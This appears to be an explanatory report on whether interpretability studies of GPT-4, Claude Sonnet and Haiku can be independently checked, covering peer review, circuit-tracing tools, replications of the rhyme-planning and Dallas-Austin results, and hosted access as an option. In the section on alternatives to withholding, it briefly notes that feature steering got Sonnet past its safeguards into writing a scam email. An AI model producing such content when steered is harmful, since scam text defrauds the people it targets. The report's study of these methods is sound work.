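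OpenAI released its training code, a viewer for GPT-2 and GPT-4 features, and a full set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Outsiders can browse GPT-4's features and repeat the method on other models, and Alibaba's Qwen team reused part of the training recipe. But outsiders can't check the study's most informative result, that GPT-4 with the dictionary in place predicts text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Readers have less reason to distrust this figure than a favorable one, since it reflects poorly on OpenAI's own dictionary.

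Lindsey and colleagues provide interactive graphs for Haiku. A reader can click on a feature in the Dallas example, see the texts on which it fires and decide whether "Texas" is a fair label. Readers can check only the cases that the team chose to present in this way.

### Peer review

As part of his complaint about peer review, Stephen Casper wrote that the Sonnet paper failed to discuss earlier work on interpretability illusions, including the 2021 study of BERT, although its methods seemed prone to such illusions. He argued that reviewers normally catch these gaps, but Anthropic doesn't submit its interpretability work for peer review.

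OpenAI submitted its GPT-4 study, by Gao and colleagues, to peer review. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted it for an oral presentation in 2025. Independent experts therefore examined the argument, the choice of measures and the treatment of earlier work, based on the evidence in the paper. But reviewers don't normally rerun experiments, and outsiders couldn't have rerun these without access to GPT-4, so peer review doesn't replace repeating the work on the same model.

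Anthropic's Sonnet paper appeared on arXiv in May 2026, two years after publication, giving researchers a fixed copy that is easy to find and cite. The abstract includes the study's main limitations.

But arXiv doesn't peer-review what it hosts, and the paper still withholds Sonnet's size and some units. Its key results still include the statement that "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", one of the sentences Casper had criticised as too general. A reviewer might have asked the team to say how many features and how many models this statement covers.

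### Open tools for circuit tracing

When Anthropic published its Haiku study in March 2025, there was no public code for making the same kind of graph. Two months later, the company released code for making them with open-weight models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two members of its fellows programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the code with mentors from the Haiku team. EleutherAI independently wrote another version.

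*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the Anthropic library, which finds a graph, displays it and lets users change features to test it. The library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work on such circuits stopped at 2 billion. Users still need transcoders for the model they want to study, and these are often much larger than the model. The library saves memory by keeping much of each transcoder on disk until it is needed.

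People without suitable hardware can make graphs through Neuronpedia's website, and had made over 7,000 by August 2025. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* lists a tutorial that uses free Google Colab hardware to repeat findings from the Haiku study. Neuronpedia later added circuit tracing for Gemma 3.

Training new transcoders is harder. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a review of the early replications. They calculated that storing activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters takes more than 130 terabytes. This helps explain why outsiders have mostly traced circuits in small models.

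### Which Haiku findings held on open models

Researchers have tested two of the best-known Haiku findings on open models, though not always with Anthropic's tools.

| Finding in Haiku | Open model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A two-step route from Dallas to Austin, plus a shortcut | Gemma 2 2B | Found |
| Planning a rhyme at the line break | Gemma 2 2B | Not found |
| Planning a rhyme at the line break | Qwen3, up to 14B | The larger models set the rhyme early but rarely build the line towards it |
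| Planning a rhyme at the line break | Gemma 3 27B | Rhyme information at the line break affects the ending |
| Planning a rhyme at the line break | Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B | Rhyme information is present at the line break but has almost no effect |

#### From Dallas to Austin

The two-step result replicated well in Gemma 2 2B. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". Like Haiku, it also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

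The direct paths are informative because critics had shown that cross-layer transcoders can merge two steps into one. Anthropic made its Gemma graphs with Gemma Scope's transcoders, which cover one layer each, so such merging is unlikely to explain the shortcut in Gemma. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the shortcut in Haiku is real too. However, Anthropic employees took part in this work, so it isn't a fully independent check.

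#### Rhymes in small models

The rhyme result was harder to repeat. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the carrot prompt that Anthropic had used on Haiku. Gemma completed the rhyme with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The team counted a feature as planning "habit" only if it promoted that word. Suppressing the feature early also had to change the next word, change at least one word on the way to "habit", and remove "habit" from the line.

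No feature passed the test. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when Gemma was about to write the word, which suggests that it didn't plan the word in advance. The test could miss a plan if the dictionary had no feature for the planned word, but it did detect planning when the same model wrote code. In one case, Gemma wrote a comma as part of code to sort a list by its second column. Suppressing the feature for the "1" that came later made it close the bracket instead.

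*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, separates two parts of what Anthropic had called planning. In forward planning, an early representation causes the model to write a certain word later. In backward planning, that representation also shapes the words in between, so that the planned word fits.

Hanna and Ameisen first tried a simple case. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an". Qwen3 14B usually got this right, while the two smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, so Qwen3 14B was using the planned word to choose the article.

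They then tested couplets, using 985 first lines. Without any intervention, Qwen3 14B rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with features for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so these models did set the rhyme in advance.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each line and asked the steered model to supply it. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the words it had written under steering, so the steered wording hadn't made the new rhyme noticeably more likely. In Haiku, by contrast, Anthropic had traced how the planned "rabbit" influenced the earlier word "like".

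#### Rhymes in larger models

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested larger models without transcoders. They recorded a model's activation at one token and layer while it read a line with one rhyme, then inserted that activation at the same position while the model completed a couplet with another rhyme. If the model switched to the first line's rhyme, it must have been using rhyme information from that token and layer.

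In Gemma 3 27B, inserting the activation at the line break in layer 33 produced the other rhyme 63% of the time. In early layers, changing the last word of the first line had a strong effect instead, and around layer 30 the relevant information moved from that word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. Changing only what those heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the full effect. Anthropic's graphs for Haiku couldn't have explained why heads like these attend to the rhyme word.

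The same change at the line break had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. A linear probe could decode the rhyme from the line break in both models, but the models kept relying on the last word of the first line. Llama is more than twice the size of Gemma, so size alone can't explain the difference.

These results make Anthropic's account of Haiku more believable, because at least one open model also uses the line break to prepare a rhyme. But they don't confirm it, since Ma and Rui tested whether the model followed a rhyming sound, not whether it had chosen a particular word and built the line around it. The 63% figure also comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%.

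#### Arithmetic and a mechanism known in advance

Other work has raised doubts about how attribution graphs represent numbers. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues cites evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs show a lookup table, as they did for Haiku's addition. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders can "shatter" a shape like the helix into separate features, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature may therefore predict the model's answers correctly but misrepresent how it stores numbers.

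Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on GPT-2 Small, where researchers already had an explanation to compare the results with. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. A 2023 study had found neurons that promote numbers above the starting year and suppress those below it.

Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and found some that clearly favoured later years. But the most influential one promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after a start of 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. The transcoder had found relevant features without being told what to look for, but they suggested a different mechanism from the one in the earlier study. Goodfire also hand-picked the features it displayed from a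 graph of a single prompt, which may explain why some were so narrow.

### Withholding and its alternatives

The case for secrecy is strongest for a model's parameters, because a competitor could use them to copy the product and a user could remove its safeguards. Releasing only the dictionary would avoid much of this risk, but outsiders could do little with it because they would have no activations to run through it.

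The safety risk of disclosing plot units or a parameter count is less obvious. Competition is the more likely reason for keeping these secret, and it becomes less convincing with time. Sonnet was more than two years old when the arXiv version appeared. Its size might still reveal something about the design of its successors, but withholding it denies readers a number that bears directly on the paper's main claim.

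Hosted access is one way to allow stricter checks without giving away the model. Researchers send prompts to a computer that runs the model and get back its feature values. Neuronpedia does this for open models, and Hanna and colleagues planned to support NDIF, a shared computing cluster that runs models remotely. A company could do the same for a closed model and let outsiders choose the prompt, the feature and the steering strength. The 24-hour public test of Golden Gate Claude came close to this, but Anthropic chose the feature and its strength.

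Such a service would have its own problems. Steering can get around safeguards, as it did when Sonnet wrote a scam email, so the company would probably block some features, including many that a safety auditor would most want to test. Users would have to trust that the company was running the model it said it was. The company could also close the service, as Goodfire did with the one for its Llama dictionaries.

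A company could also embed outside evaluators. They could repeat an experiment on the same model, inspect features too dangerous to publish and try prompts the original team didn't choose. Readers would have to trust the evaluators instead of the original researchers, which is an improvement only if the evaluators can publish unfavourable results without the company's approval. Anthropic's fellows programme already brings outside researchers together with its staff, but the fellows who wrote the circuit-tracing library built it for open models.

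Outsiders could judge how often the method fails, and on what kinds of text, without access to the model if Anthropic published the prompts and graphs for the roughly three-quarters of attempts on Haiku that gave no satisfying insight. Anthropic has done something similar for open models by releasing graphs that its researchers hadn't yet analysed and inviting others to look for circuits in them. Outsiders are also building tools for replicating interpretability papers, and a recent Neuronpedia newsletter lists a test version of one by Zach Goldfine.
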